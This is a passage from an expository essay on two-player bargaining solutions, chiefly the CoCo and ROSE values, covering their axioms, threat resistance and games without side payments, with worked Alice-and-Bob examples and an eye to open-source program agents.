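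In Nash's process, each player first declares a fallback strategy. The two fallbacks determine the disagreement payoffs, a for Alice and b for Bob. The players then choose the actions with the largest total payoff, s, and split the gain over disagreement equally. Alice gets a + ½(s − a − b), which simplifies to ½s + ½(a − b). The fallbacks affect her share only through a − b, so she chooses hers to maximize a − b and Bob chooses his to minimize it, which is the zero-sum game in the formula.

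If Alice declared that she would cooperate even without a deal, and Bob declared that he would defect, the disagreement point would be (0,4) and she would end up with only 2. So she declares that she will defect, and Bob does the same.

The game where Alice and Bob each yield or insist had five candidate disagreement points, and the same reasoning selects one. Whatever Bob does, Alice gets a larger difference by insisting than by yielding. If she insists, Bob can make the difference 4 by yielding or −1 by insisting, so he insists too. The disagreement point is therefore (0,1), and the CoCo value is (3½, 4½).

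This game also shows that the value does not determine the players' actions. Three of the four cells have the same total, 8, so the players can reach the value in more than one way. Alice and Bob could both yield, with Alice paying Bob ½, or Bob alone could insist and pay Alice ½. Two programs that compute the same value could still fail to cooperate if they choose different ways to reach it, so they would need a shared rule for breaking ties.

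Several theorists built solutions on variable threats. Nash applied his own solution to the disagreement point that the threats produced, Howard Raiffa required equal gains, and Ehud Kalai and Robert Rosenthal applied the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Kalai and Kalai (2011) point out in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* that these solutions all coincide when the players can make side payments, as does a value that Reinhard Selten proposed in 1960. John Harsanyi's 1963 solution gives the same result for two players.

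The solutions coincide because, with payments, one player always gains exactly what the other loses along the frontier. The possible gains over any disagreement point therefore form a symmetric triangle, where symmetry and efficiency are enough to require equal gains, and the axioms on which Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky differ have no effect. In the game of yielding and insisting, for example, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution from the disagreement point (0,1) was (4.2, 3.8) without payments, but with payments it is (3½, 4½), like the others.

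This is useful for open-source agents because, in a game with money, two programmers who favor different bargaining rules could still have the same target, as long as they use the same exchange rate and both let threats determine the disagreement point.

### The axioms

For games where both players know all the payoffs, Kalai and Kalai prove that the CoCo value is the only rule that satisfies five axioms:

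- *Efficiency.* The players' values add up to the largest possible total.
- *Shift invariance.* Adding a constant to all of a player's payoffs adds the same constant to that player's value.
- *Payoff dominance.* If one player gets more than the other in every cell, that player's value is at least as large as the other's.
- *Invariance to redundant strategies.* Adding an action that is equivalent to a mixture of existing actions changes nothing.
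- *Monotonicity in actions.* Giving a player an extra action never lowers that player's value.

The proof is short enough to carry out on Alice and Bob. Take any rule that satisfies the axioms.

1. Give Bob an extra action that yields (4,4) whatever Alice does. By monotonicity, his value cannot fall. The largest total is still 8, so Alice's value cannot rise.
2. Now take away Alice's option to cooperate. By monotonicity again, her value cannot rise.
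3. In the game that remains, Alice defects and Bob chooses among (7,0), (1,1) and (4,4). Alice never gets less than Bob, so by payoff dominance her value is at least as large as his. (The axiom requires her to get strictly more, but shift invariance allows a tiny increase in her payoffs to deal with the ties.)
4. The largest total is still 8, because of Bob's extra action. Alice's value in this game is therefore at least 4, and since no step could have raised it, her value in the original game is at least 4 too.
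5. The same argument with the players' roles reversed gives Bob at least 4. Since the total is 8, each gets exactly 4.

The redundancy axiom is necessary only in games where the best strategy in the zero-sum part mixes actions. Payoff dominance makes the rule treat the players evenly. Without it, a rule could add a fixed payment from Alice to Bob to every result and still satisfy the other four axioms.

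For games with private information, Kalai and Kalai add a sixth axiom, that a player who learns more never gets a lower value. In their example, two hot-dog vendors choose between an airport and a beach, where demand depends on the weather. If neither knows the weather, the CoCo value is (95,145). If only the first vendor learns it, the value is (115,145), and if only the second does, it is (85,175). Information helps the vendor who has it, but can make the other worse off. Getting players to report what they know is harder, and Kalai and Kalai's general method works only if the players can observe the true state of the world after the game.

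Rong and Halpern (2018), in *Cooperative Equilibrium*, start from people's tendency to cooperate in games like the prisoner's dilemma. They work out how much each player could get if the other always made a best response, then look for the strategies that beat this benchmark by the largest margin for both. To compare their solution with the CoCo value, they convert games without side payments into games with them. The two solutions have similar formulas, and their axioms differ in only one place.

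### Games without money

In many games, players can't pay each other, and Alice and Bob then can't get the payoff (4,4). But the CoCo value can be extended to these games with an imaginary currency that is valid only near one point on the frontier.

1. Choose a point on the frontier and read off the local exchange rate, meaning the rate at which the players' payoffs trade against each other there.
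2. Use this rate to convert all payoffs into a common unit.
3. Compute the CoCo value, and convert the result back into each player's own utility.
4. If the result is the point you started from, stop. Nobody owes a payment, so it doesn't matter that the currency is imaginary. Otherwise, try another point.

On the upper part of Alice and Bob's frontier, Bob gives up 1 for every 3 that Alice gains, so one unit of his utility is worth 3 of hers. Multiplying his payoffs by 3 turns the four outcomes into (6,6) if both cooperate, (0,12) if only Alice does, (7,0) if only Bob does and (1,3) if both defect. The largest total is 12. In the difference game both players still defect, and the difference is 1 − 3 = −2. Each player gets half the total, adjusted by half the difference, so the CoCo value is 6 − 1 = 5 for Alice and 6 + 1 = 7 for Bob. Dividing Bob's 7 by 3 to return to his original units gives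 (5, 2⅓). This point lies on the same part of the frontier, so the exchange rate there matches the one used to calculate it.

No other point on the frontier matches the value calculated at its own exchange rate. On the lower part of the frontier, one unit of Bob's utility is worth only half a unit of Alice's. At that rate, the calculation gives (3¾, 6½), but Bob can't get more than 4 from any outcome. At the corner, (6, 2), any rate between those of the upper and lower parts is possible, but none of them gives Alice more than 5.

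The result, (5, 2⅓), is also the Nash solution. Bob's gain of 1⅓ over mutual defection is worth 4 at the local exchange rate, the same as Alice's gain. The Nash solution always makes the gains equal at this rate, because a small move along the frontier from the solution raises one player's gain and lowers the other's by the same percentage. The construction therefore extends the Nash solution to games without a given disagreement point. When the best threats depend on the exchange rate, it determines the threats and the rate together.

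The units of utility no longer matter, because the local rate adjusts to any change in them. But both programs must now be written with the same assumption about whether payments are possible. If Bob's program searches for a proof that Alice's cooperates and pays 2, while Alice's program pays nothing and searches for a proof that Bob's cooperates with probability 5/6, both searches fail.

Harsanyi reached this solution in 1963 by a different route, extending Nash's variable threats to any number of players. His solution exists under fairly mild conditions. It is unique for two players, but he remarked that larger groups could have more than one solution. Such groups would need a further rule to choose one.

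For games with money and more than two players, Kohlberg and Neyman give a formula based on threat power. The *threat power* of a group is the value of a zero-sum game between the group and everyone else, played over the difference in their total payoffs. For each group size, they average the threat power of the groups that include a given player. The player's value is the average of these results over all sizes. In the two-player game, Alice has threat power 0 alone and 8 together with Bob, so her value is again 4. Payoff dominance is not a reasonable axiom for more than two players, so they use other axioms, including one that gives every player zero if every group has zero threat power.

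### The threat button

The main objection to the CoCo value is that it rewards players for being able to hurt each other. Suppose Alice gets a button that reduces Bob's payoff by 4 units. She can press it whatever Bob does, without reducing her own payoff.

The largest total is still 8, because nobody has to press the button. But in the zero-sum game Alice now defects and presses the button. If Bob cooperates, the payoffs are (7,−4), a difference of 11. If he defects, they are (1,−3), a difference of 4. He defects, so the zero-sum game is worth 4 instead of 0, and the CoCo value is (4 + 2, 4 − 2) = (6,2).

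Alice and Bob cooperate as before, and she leaves the button alone, but she no longer pays him. She has gained 2, half the damage the button could do. If the button destroyed 8 units, the value would be (8,0), with Bob paying Alice 2. He would be worse off than if the button didn't exist and both players defected.

The problem remains without money. The button moves the disagreement point to (1,−3), and the Nash solution from there is also (6,2), compared with (5, 2⅓) before.

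A threat has less effect the more it costs to carry out. If pressing the original button cost Alice 1, the zero-sum game would be worth 3 and the value would be (5½, 2½). At a cost of 4 or more, the button would have no effect. Kalai and Kalai contrast the CoCo value with an older method that measures each player's strength separately, by the most that player can guarantee. Under that method, the button would give Alice 6 however much it cost her to press, because what she loses by keeping Bob's payoff down does not count. Kohlberg and Neyman consider it an essential advantage of Harsanyi's solution over Shapley's original one that it includes this cost.

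Still, the formula rewards the ability to harm the other player as much as it rewards having a good alternative. In another of Kalai and Kalai's examples, a manufacturer can make an item for 4 that a distributor can sell for 10, and each gets 3. If another buyer would pay the manufacturer 6, the manufacturer gets 4 and the distributor gets 2, which seems reasonable because the manufacturer has a real alternative. Each unit that the alternative is worth to the manufacturer shifts half a unit from the distributor to the manufacturer. Each unit of damage that Alice's free button could do to Bob also shifts half a unit from Bob to Alice, because only the difference between the disagreement payoffs affects the split.

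A rule that rewards threats gives players a reason to acquire ways to harm each other. Players may spend resources on these even if nobody ever uses them, and an accident or a failed negotiation could cause the threatened harm.

### Do extra actions always help their owner?

The result depends on monotonicity in actions, the axiom that gaining an action never lowers a player's value. This axiom can be questioned even though players can ignore actions they don't like, because other players may treat them differently for having the option.

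For example, in Chicken, two drivers race toward each other, and each can swerve or go straight. The game where Alice and Bob yield or insist has this structure, with payoffs of (6,2) if only Alice goes straight and (0,1) if they crash. Suppose that Alice's car has no steering wheel, through no fault of hers, so she can only go straight. Bob should swerve for his own sake, since he gets 2 if he swerves and 1 if they crash. Alice then gets 6. If she had a steering wheel, Bob could reasonably ask her to swerve some of the time, and she would get less.

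The axiom rules this out. Alice's CoCo value is 3½ with a steering wheel, so it cannot be higher without one. The formula gives (3½, 4½) in both cases. Without the wheel, Bob swerves and Alice pays him 2½ for doing so. Bob has leverage because he can threaten to crash into Alice's car, which can't avoid him. A crash would lower his payoff by 1 and hers by 6.

The argument for Alice's button has the same weakness. If she could only defect and press, Bob might accept a bad deal, because refusing couldn't change her behavior. The axiom then implies that she must do at least as well when she has her other actions back. But Bob could sensibly make concessions to someone who has to press the button without making them to someone who can choose not to.

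Kalai and Kalai defend the axiom with an example about a shared lawn. If exactly one of two neighbors waters it, that neighbor gets 1 and the other gets 5. Otherwise, both get 0. The CoCo value is (3,3), so one waters and the other pays 2. Now suppose the second neighbor's sprinkler breaks. The first would still rather water the lawn without payment than let it die. But if a rule selected (1,5) for this reason, each neighbor would have a reason to break their own sprinkler first. Under the CoCo value the result remains (3,3), so neither neighbor gains by doing this.

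They point out that the neighbor with the working sprinkler can commit too, by telling a gardener to water only if the other pays 4. This would lead to (5,1), and (3,3) is a compromise between the two commitments. Kalai and Kalai concede that which outcome is reasonable depends on the background. If the first neighbor owned the lawn and the second merely liked looking at it, charging for the view might seem unfair, and (1,5) would be more reasonable.

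A rule with the axiom rewards players for acquiring weapons, but a rule without it may reward them for disabling their own actions. The second danger is serious for open-source agents, because a programmer can disable an action just by writing a program that never takes it.

### Are the threats real?

Some of the discomfort with the button may come from things the payoffs leave out. People usually care about each other, and if Alice cares about Bob, hurting him also hurts her. If this lowered her payoff from pressing the button by 2, the value would be (5,3) instead of (6,2). People also live under laws and customs that forbid most threats, which are themselves agreements reached through earlier bargaining. A negotiation in which anyone may threaten anything is one in which all these agreements have lapsed. It is natural to dislike this idea, but that doesn't show that the CoCo value is wrong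 about what would happen without the agreements.

This reply works better for people than for programs. An open-source agent has only the goals and restraints that its author wrote into it, and it may meet another agent it has no prior agreement with.

Alice also might not carry out her threat to press the button. If pressing it hurt her even slightly, she would have no reason to do it once talks had failed, and Bob could argue that she makes the threat only because she expects him to give in. On this view, the disagreement point should be whatever actually happens when talks fail. This also gives players a better reason to accept the rule, because each can see that the agreement improves on the actual alternative. But when players always agree, nobody observes the alternative. One possible solution is to assume that talks sometimes fail and use what the players do then.

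However, an agent that chooses its whole policy in advance can have a reason to include a threat it would regret carrying out. If others can predict the policy, the threat may change what they do, and the agent may never have to act on it. Open-source agents are in this position. If Alice's program contains the line "if no proof is found, defect and press the button", Bob's program can read that line, and Alice's program will do what it says if talks fail. The threatened outcome is therefore also the realistic disagreement point.

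### Fallbacks without threats

The ROSE value is one attempt to stop rewarding threats. A simpler fix keeps the even split of the gains and changes only the fallback, which must be an equilibrium. Each player's fallback strategy must be a best response to the other's, so neither player can choose a strategy merely to hurt the other.

The natural version uses a *correlated equilibrium*, in which a shared random signal recommends an action to each player and no player can gain by ignoring the recommendation. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the recommendations are independent. Programs that can randomize jointly to carry out an agreement can presumably also randomize jointly without one. Correlated equilibria are also much easier to compute than Nash equilibria, and any mixture of two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium.

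In the original Alice and Bob game, mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium, so the result is still (4,4). If we add the button and pressing it lowers Alice's payoff by 0.1, she never presses it in equilibrium. The result therefore stays at (4,4), whereas the CoCo value is (5.95, 2.05).

The repair works less well if pressing the button doesn't lower Alice's payoff at all. She then gets 1 from mutual defection whether she presses or not, so pressing is also a best response. The equilibrium payoffs include (1,1), (1,−3) and everything between them, so the target can be anywhere from (4,4) to (6,2). Even if pressing the button lowered her payoff, Alice could bring this about by changing her preferences before the bargaining so that she enjoyed pressing it.

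Multiple equilibria are a problem even without buttons. In the game where Alice and Bob each choose to yield or insist, mixtures of the two efficient equilibria, (6,2) and (3,5), cover the entire frontier. Requiring the fallback to be a correlated equilibrium therefore doesn't rule out any point on the frontier, and the programs still have to choose one.

With three or more players, the programs would also have to agree on what a group could achieve by itself. That depends on whether the other players would act as one team or as individuals, and each assumption can allow many equilibria.

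## The ROSE value

The *ROSE value* (Random-Order Surplus Extraction) divides the gains from cooperation without rewarding players for harm they could do without hurting themselves. Diffractor, a pseudonymous writer on decision theory, proposed it in 2022. Diffractor's earlier post *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* concluded that a rule can stop rewarding threats only if it gives up monotonicity in actions, the axiom that gaining an extra action never lowers a player's value. It also suggested correlated equilibria as fallbacks but left open which one to use. The ROSE value gives a single pair of payoffs in any game where the players can pay each other.

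### When only one player can act

In the simplest case, Alice has no choice of action and can only offer Bob money. Suppose she must defect in the Alice and Bob game. Bob then chooses between cooperating, which yields (7,0), and defecting, which yields (1,1). One unit of either player's utility is again worth one unit of money (exchange rate r = 1).

The total is larger if Bob cooperates, so the only question is how much Alice should pay him. Without a deal, Bob's best option is to defect and get 1. The ROSE value gives him only that amount, so Alice pays him 1 (plus a cent, so that he prefers the deal), and the result is (6,1). The CoCo value of this game is (3½, 3½), because it also credits Bob with the 6 units that Alice would lose if he defected.

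A more obvious fix is to assume that Bob would do whatever is best for himself if talks failed, and then to split the gain over that outcome equally. But under this rule, a tiny change in payoffs can greatly change the split. Suppose Bob has a third action, which yields (5, 0.99). He would still defect without a deal, so the equal split is (3½, 3½). If the third action gave him 1.01 instead, he would choose it over defecting, so the fallback would be (5, 1.01) and the equal split about (5½, 1½). Bob would lose about 2 units because one of his own payoffs rose by 0.02, whereas under the ROSE value he would gain 0.01.

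### The uniqueness proof

When only Bob acts, the ROSE value is the only rule that satisfies five axioms. Efficiency and invariance to redundant actions carry over from the CoCo value's axioms, and the other three are:

- *Guaranteed payoffs.* Neither player gets less than they can guarantee without the other's help.
- *Monotonicity for Bob.* An extra action never lowers Bob's value.
- *Threat resistance.* Nothing changes if Bob gets free buttons that destroy some of either player's payoff and that he can press alongside any action.

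The proof starts from an artificial game and turns it into the real one. Here is the proof for the game in which Alice can only defect.

1. Give Bob an invented action that yields (6,1). From the real game, let him keep only the actions that give Alice at least 6, which here means cooperation. Bob can guarantee himself 1, Alice gets at least 6 whatever he does, and the largest total is 7. The value must therefore be (6,1).
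2. Add free buttons that destroy payoffs. By threat resistance, the value is still (6,1).
3. Add defection, which yields (1,1). Bob could already produce this outcome by taking the invented action and destroying 5 units of Alice's payoff, so by redundancy the value stays the same.
4. Remove the buttons and the invented action. Bob has lost options, so by monotonicity he gets at most 1. He can still guarantee 1 by defecting, so he gets exactly 1, and by efficiency Alice gets 6. What remains is the real game.

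The same steps work in any game where only Bob acts, because an action that gives Alice less than her ROSE value never gives Bob more than his.

Monotonicity is easier to accept here than it was for the CoCo value. Alice's only move is to pay, so she can't respond to Bob's new options by demanding that he use them in a particular way. The proof relies mainly on threat resistance, which someone who thinks that free threats should count will reject.

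### Two active players

When both players can act, it is unclear which should adapt to the other. In Chicken, Alice can declare that she will drive straight and that Bob has no good reason to crash into her. Bob can declare the same to Alice. If neither accepts the other's reasoning, they crash. The problem is much easier if one player moves first and the other responds, so the ROSE value is the average of the results for the two possible orders.

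Let S1 be the most that Alice can extract by moving first. It is the maximum, over all her strategies, including mixed ones, of this difference:

- the largest joint payoff that Bob's reply could produce, minus
- the largest payoff that Bob's reply could give Bob himself.

The second quantity is what Alice must leave Bob to get his help. S2 is the corresponding amount for Bob when he moves first. If M is the largest joint payoff in the whole game, the ROSE value is:

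- Alice: ½M + ½(S1 − S2)
- Bob: ½M − ½(S1 − S2)

The CoCo formula has the same form, but it replaces S1 − S2 with the value of a contest over the difference in payoffs. The calculation for Alice and Bob is below.

1. If Alice cooperates, the best total is 8, and Bob could get 4 for himself, which leaves her 4. If she defects, the best total is 7, and Bob could get only 1, which leaves her 6. Mixtures give results in between, so S1 = 6.
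2. If Bob cooperates, the best total is 8, and Alice could get 7 for herself, which leaves him 1. If he defects, the best total is 4, and she could get 1, which leaves him 3. So S2 = 3.
3. M is 8, so the ROSE value is (4 + 1½, 4 − 1½) = (5½, 2½).

Both players cooperate, and Alice pays Bob ½. Under the CoCo value she paid him 2.

Each order corresponds to a short negotiation. If Alice moves first, she commits to defecting and offers Bob 1 to cooperate, for a result of (6,1). Bob then points out that they would have one more unit in total if she cooperated too. He offers to leave her the 6 she has secured, and they end up at (6,2). If Bob moves first, he commits to defecting and offers Alice 1 to cooperate, for a result of (1,3). She then proposes mutual cooperation, leaves him his 3 and keeps 5. The average of (6,2) and (5,3) is (5½, 2½).

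In the calculation, the player who moves second sees the first player's probabilities but not the action. An example by Alex Mennen shows why. Alice says "heads", "tails" or "pass", and Bob says "heads" or "tails". Alice wins 1 from Bob if they match, loses 1 if they differ, and wins ½ if she passes. Bob can limit her to ½ by choosing at random. If the second player could see the action, Alice would get ½ by moving first and 1 by moving second. Her average would be ¾, so Bob would lose more than he needs to. When the second player sees only the probabilities, Alice gets ½ in either order.

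The ROSE value can also be described as an equal split from a fallback, in which each player holds the other to what the other would get by moving second. This idea comes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's rule for answering unfair offers. For Alice and Bob, the fallback is (5,2), and they split the remaining unit equally.

All of this assumes that whoever moves second maximizes their own payoff. Bob might instead commit in advance to a policy for responding to Alice's moves, which would effectively make him the first mover. Alice could then commit to a way of responding to policies, and so on without end. At all of these extra levels, the best policy is to punish everything except surrender. The ROSE value stops below them, where neither player has a reason to extort the other.

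This cutoff has a clear purpose, but it is a stipulation. It also fits open-source agents awkwardly, because each program is already a policy for responding to the other. Neither program moves first, and the random order exists only in the formula.

### The threat button

Suppose Alice again has a button that destroys 4 units of Bob's payoff without changing hers. If she moves first and presses it, the joint payoff and the most that Bob could get for himself both fall by 4. Their difference doesn't change, so S1 is still 6. If Bob moves first, the amount he must give Alice depends only on her own payoffs, so S2 is still 3. The largest total is also the same, because nobody has to press the button. The result therefore remains (5½, 2½), however much the button can destroy. The CoCo value, by contrast, raised Alice's payoff by half of the damage she could threaten.

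The formula also handles the case where Alice enjoys pressing the button. If pressing it were worth 0.1 to her, S1 would rise to 6.1 and S2 would fall to 2.9, for a result of (5.6, 2.4). Bob compensates her for exactly the 0.1 she gives up by not pressing it. When the fallback was a correlated equilibrium, Alice only had to enjoy pressing the button slightly for the whole threat to affect the result.

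### Conditional threats

The argument about the button works only because the button hurts Bob equally whatever he does. A threat that depends on his reply can still benefit the player who makes it.

The ROSE value changes if Alice gains a new action that is like defection, except that Bob gets −k, with k ≥ 0, if he defects too. The outcomes are (7,0) if Bob cooperates and (1,−k) if he defects. Previously, when Alice moved first and defected, she had to leave Bob 1 because he could get 1 by defecting. With the new action, his best payoff is 0, from cooperating, so Alice can keep the entire 7. S1 rises from 6 to 7, S2 stays at 3, and the ROSE value becomes (6,2).

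| Bob's payoff if he defects against the new action | ROSE value | CoCo value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6, 2 | 4½, 3½ |
| −2 | 6, 2 | 5½, 2½ |
| −6 | 6, 2 | 7½, ½ |
| −100 | 6, 2 | 7½, ½ |

Under the ROSE value, Alice gains ½ however severe the punishment is. Under the CoCo value, her gain grows with k until k reaches 6, when Bob does better in the zero-sum contest by cooperating. She then gets 7½, more than any outcome in the table gives her.

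No other conditional threat could raise S1 further. Alice must leave Bob at least his payoff from whatever reply she asks for, so she can't get more than her own payoff in that outcome, which is at most 7. When Bob moves first, her threat doesn't help her. If Bob acquires a matching action that punishes Alice for defecting, S2 rises from 3 to 4 and the result returns to (5½, 2½). A player can still profit from threats, but making a threat more severe than it needs to be brings no further gain.

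A good rule may need to take some conditional threats into account. Suppose Bob can steal Alice's gold, and she can guard it so that trying to steal it would hurt him badly. Guarding the gold fits the definition of a conditional threat, since it makes one of Bob's actions worse for him and doesn't change the others. But most people would want Alice to get a better deal because she can protect her property. It is also hard to distinguish a penalty for one reply from a reward for the other. A rule immune to extortion would need some account of which outcomes a player is entitled to, and the payoffs don't include that information.

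### The cost of dropping monotonicity

The ROSE value avoids the uniqueness proof for the CoCo value by violating monotonicity in actions when both players act. In the Chicken game where Alice and Bob each yield or insist, the ROSE value is (4½, 3½). If Alice's car has no steering wheel, so that she can only insist, the value is (6,2). When Alice moves first, she gets 6 in either case. When Bob moves first, she gets 6 if she can't yield but only 3 if she can, because he can then commit to insisting and rely on her to yield.

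Critics of the axiom wanted this answer for a car that simply came without a steering wheel, but Alice would gain just as much by removing the wheel herself. The ROSE value also creates the incentive that Kalai and Kalai warned about in their example of the shared lawn. With two working sprinklers the ROSE value is (3,3), but if the second neighbor's sprinkler is broken it is (1,5), so either neighbor would gain 2 by breaking their own sprinkler first. An extra action can lower a player's ROSE value because the value averages over both orders of moving, and an extra action is only guaranteed not to hurt a player who is certain to move first.

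### Games without money

The imaginary-currency method that extended the CoCo value to games where Alice and Bob can't pay each other also applies to the ROSE value. A point on the Pareto frontier is a *ROSE point* if calculating the ROSE value at that point's local exchange rate leads back to the same point.

As before, the local rate r is 3 on the upper part of the frontier, ½ on the lower part, and any value between ½ and 3 at the corner (6,2). At these rates, the largest total is 6 + 2r, S1 is 7 − r, and S2 is 4r − 1. The formula therefore gives Alice 7 − 1½r and reproduces the starting point in three places.

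| Exchange rate r | Largest total | S1 | S2 | ROSE point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 4 | 11 | 2½, 3.17 |
| ⅔ | 7⅓ | 6⅓ | 1⅔ | 6, 2 |
| ½ | 7 | 6½ | 1 | 6¼, 1½ |

The CoCo method has only one such point in this game, but ROSE has more than one. Bob would prefer the outcome in the top row, and Alice would prefer the one in the bottom row. Two programs that both contain the ROSE rule could therefore search for different ROSE points and end up with (1,1).

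Another way to apply the rule is to first turn the game into a bargaining problem, where the players get the disagreement payoffs of (1,1) unless they both name the same outcome. A player who moves first in this new game demands their ideal payoff, which is 6½ for Alice and 3⅔ for Bob, as in the Kalai-Smorodinsky calculation.

The formula then reduces to the condition that both players fall short of their ideal payoffs by the same amount, measured at the local exchange rate. (The Nash solution equalizes their gains instead.) On the upper part of the frontier, Alice's shortfall is 6½ − a. Bob's is 3(3⅔ − b), which equals a − 1 because b = 4 − a/3. The two are equal when a = 3¾ and b = 2¾. The corner and the lower part of the frontier contain no ROSE points, so the target is (3¾, 2¾).

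This point differs from all three earlier ROSE points. Programmers who agreed to use the ROSE value would also have to agree on whether to apply it to the original game or to the bargaining problem. Even with payments at an exchange rate of 1, the original game gives (5½, 2½), while the bargaining problem gives (4,4).

A bargaining problem can also have several ROSE points. Suppose the frontier runs in straight lines from (0,10) to (8,8) and then to (10,0), and both players get 0 if they disagree. The players are in identical positions, and the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both select (8,8). This is a ROSE point, but so are (5, 8¾) and (8¾, 5).

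Diffractor suggests treating the choice among ROSE points as a new bargaining problem and repeating the process as often as necessary. Suppose each player gets the worst of their ROSE payoffs if the players fail to agree in the new problem. For the three points of the Alice and Bob game, the new disagreement point is (2½, 1½), and one round leaves only the point (4.38, 2.54). In the symmetric problem, each round produces three new points. The range of Alice's possible payoffs shrinks from 3.75 to 1.41 and then to 0.53, but it never reaches zero.

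This process may be good enough for people, who could stop after a few rounds with little left to argue about. But two programs would need to agree on the number of rounds and on what happens after the last one. Nobody has proved that the process always converges, and it is unclear what the new disagreement point should be with more than two players.

### The disagreement point and the coin toss

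In a bargaining problem, the disagreement point affects the ROSE points only by limiting what each player can demand. Suppose disagreement in the symmetric problem gave Alice −100 instead of 0. The Nash solution would move from (8,8) to (0,10) because Alice would have much more to lose. The ROSE points would stay the same because the most each player could demand would still be 10.

The independence is only partial, and it fails in the Alice and Bob game. Disagreement gives Bob 1, which stops Alice from demanding more than 6½. If she has the button that destroys 4 units of his payoff without reducing hers, the disagreement point becomes (1,−3) and she can demand 7. The bargaining problem then has three ROSE points, at (4, 2.67), (6,2) and (6.08, 1.83), all of which are better for her than (3¾, 2¾). Destroying 1 unit would have the same effect, because she can't get more than 7 from any outcome.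 The button doesn't change the result when the ROSE rule is applied directly to the original game.

Every ROSE point of a bargaining problem is also at least as good for both players as a coin toss in which the winner picks the outcome and the loser can walk away to the disagreement point. If Alice wins the toss, she gets her ideal payoff. If Bob wins, he gets his ideal payoff, and Alice gets at most the largest total, measured at the local exchange rate, minus Bob's payoff. The ROSE point gives her the average of her ideal payoff and that upper limit, and the same is true for Bob. In the symmetric problem, the toss gives each player an expected payoff of 5, and each of the three ROSE points gives both players at least 5.

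Rachmilevitch (2014), in *Randomized dictatorship and the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution*, reports that both players do better under the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions than under this kind of coin toss. This holds if the loser gets only the disagreement payoff, but it can fail if the winner's favorite outcome gives the loser more. When Alice would lose 100 from disagreement, she gets 0 under the Nash solution and about 2.7 under Kalai-Smorodinsky, but 5 on average from the toss, because even Bob's favorite outcome avoids that loss.

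### The baker's bread

One objection is that the ROSE value gives too little to people who help others. Suppose Bob has baked some bread and can either give it to Alice or throw it away. He doesn't care which, so Alice only has to pay him a cent, however much she wants the bread. A baker paid this way probably couldn't make a living.

The usual reply is that Bob should make the deal before he bakes. If the ingredients cost a dollar, Alice must offer him $1.01. If there is only a 50% chance she will want the bread, she can promise to pay $2.02 on the days she does. This covers Bob's costs, so he keeps baking, but Alice still gets nearly all of the gain.

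The price is low because the ROSE value never gives a player more than the highest payoff available to them in the game without payments. This cap limits what players can gain from conditional threats, but it also limits the reward for a player who can do a lot for others and little for themselves.

The result changes if the players bargain over the price itself. Suppose the bread is worth $3 to Alice, and there is no sale unless both accept the same price. Each could then demand the full $3, so the ROSE value splits it equally and the bread costs $1.50. A seller who can hold out for a price has a stronger position than one who can only hand over the goods or throw them away. The programs that two open-source agents can submit determine which case applies to them, and programs that make conditional offers seem closer to bargaining over a price.

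### More than two players

Using the Shapley value, the obvious way to extend the formula to larger groups, can leave a player with less than their guaranteed payoff. The Shapley value adds players to a group one at a time and gives each the average, over all possible orders, of what their arrival contributes. A group's worth is calculated by treating the group and everyone outside it as two big players and applying the two-player formula. Suppose several housemates live with a bomb, which counts as a player. The bomb gets 0 if it explodes and −1 if it doesn't, while an explosion would harm the housemates far more. A team that includes the bomb takes on its loss from not exploding, so almost every team is 1 worse off with it as a member. In a house with nine people, the bomb's Shapley value is −0.8. It can guarantee 0 by exploding, so it would reject the agreement. The ROSE value avoids this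 by ranking all the players individually. Each player can extract surplus from those later in the order but must leave them enough to secure their help, whichever team they are on. The ROSE value averages the results over all orders and gives the bomb exactly 0, since the housemates transfer 1 to it to compensate for not exploding.

Several of the two-player properties also hold in this general version. The values add up to the largest possible total, everyone gets at least their guaranteed payoff, free buttons have no effect, and small changes in the payoffs cause only small changes in the result.

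### Open questions

The uniqueness proof covers only games with one active player. Diffractor later adapted it to two active players, but had to use axioms that were not obvious enough to be convincing. The main support for the formula for two active players is therefore its good properties and the plausibility of averaging over both orders. No one has derived it from more basic assumptions about how rational agents behave.

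It is unknown whether a ROSE point always exists in games without money. A general existence theorem covers many rules of this type, but it requires that players whose own payoffs have almost no weight still receive something for helping others. Under the ROSE value, what these players receive for helping shrinks to zero along with the weight on their payoffs, so the theorem doesn't apply.

Unlike the CoCo value, the ROSE value has not been extended to games where players have private information. How to compute it efficiently for large groups is also an open question. If the value for each order were easy to find, averaging over a random sample of orders would give an approximation.

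ProgramCrafter (2024) suggests two variants in *Looking for intuitions to extend bargaining notions*. The first averages over longer sequences in which the same player can move several times, but there is no natural way to weight the sequences. In the second, some of the value disappears with every payment.

Conditional threats may be avoidable. In a comment on the proposal, Diffractor described a possible replacement that turned out to have the same weakness, then another that provably avoids it but still needed a lot of work. Diffractor has since written about other subjects, including a series on updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses its whole policy in advance. In September 2025, Diffractor's list of sequences included no successor to the ROSE value.

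## Comparing utilities between agents

The CoCo value of (4,4) and the ROSE value of (5½, 2½) for Alice and Bob both depend on the assumption that one unit of Bob's utility is worth as much money as one unit of Alice's. Both results change at other exchange rates, and ROSE can become worse for Alice than CoCo. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions don't depend on the exchange rate.

Comparing utilities between agents raises three separate questions: whether a solution needs a common unit of utility, where that unit comes from, and whether using it is a moral judgment. For example, two players may need a common unit and get it from money without anyone deciding whose gains matter more.

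### Which solutions need a common unit

Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, distinguishes comparing levels ("is Alice better off than Bob?") from comparing differences ("would Alice gain more from this than Bob would?"). Utilitarians need to compare only differences, because they ask which option adds the most total utility. John Rawls's principle of favoring the worst-off requires comparing levels, because applying it means identifying who is worst off.

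The CoCo and ROSE values depend only on differences in utility, so the zero points of the agents' utility scales don't matter. Both values do need a common unit, which comes from side payments.

Ehud Kalai's *proportional solution*, from 1977, also needs a unit, but nothing in the game supplies it. The rule fixes a ratio between the players' gains over the disagreement point and selects the best feasible outcome with that ratio. If the ratio is one to one, the players get equal gains. Its advantage is that neither player loses when new outcomes become available, because the target can only move outward along the same line. The players can also reach the same point by bargaining in stages, using each agreement as the fallback for the next. Neither the Nash nor the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution has these properties in general. However, somebody has to choose the ratio, and two programmers working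 separately may choose differently.

### The exchange rate in the Alice and Bob game

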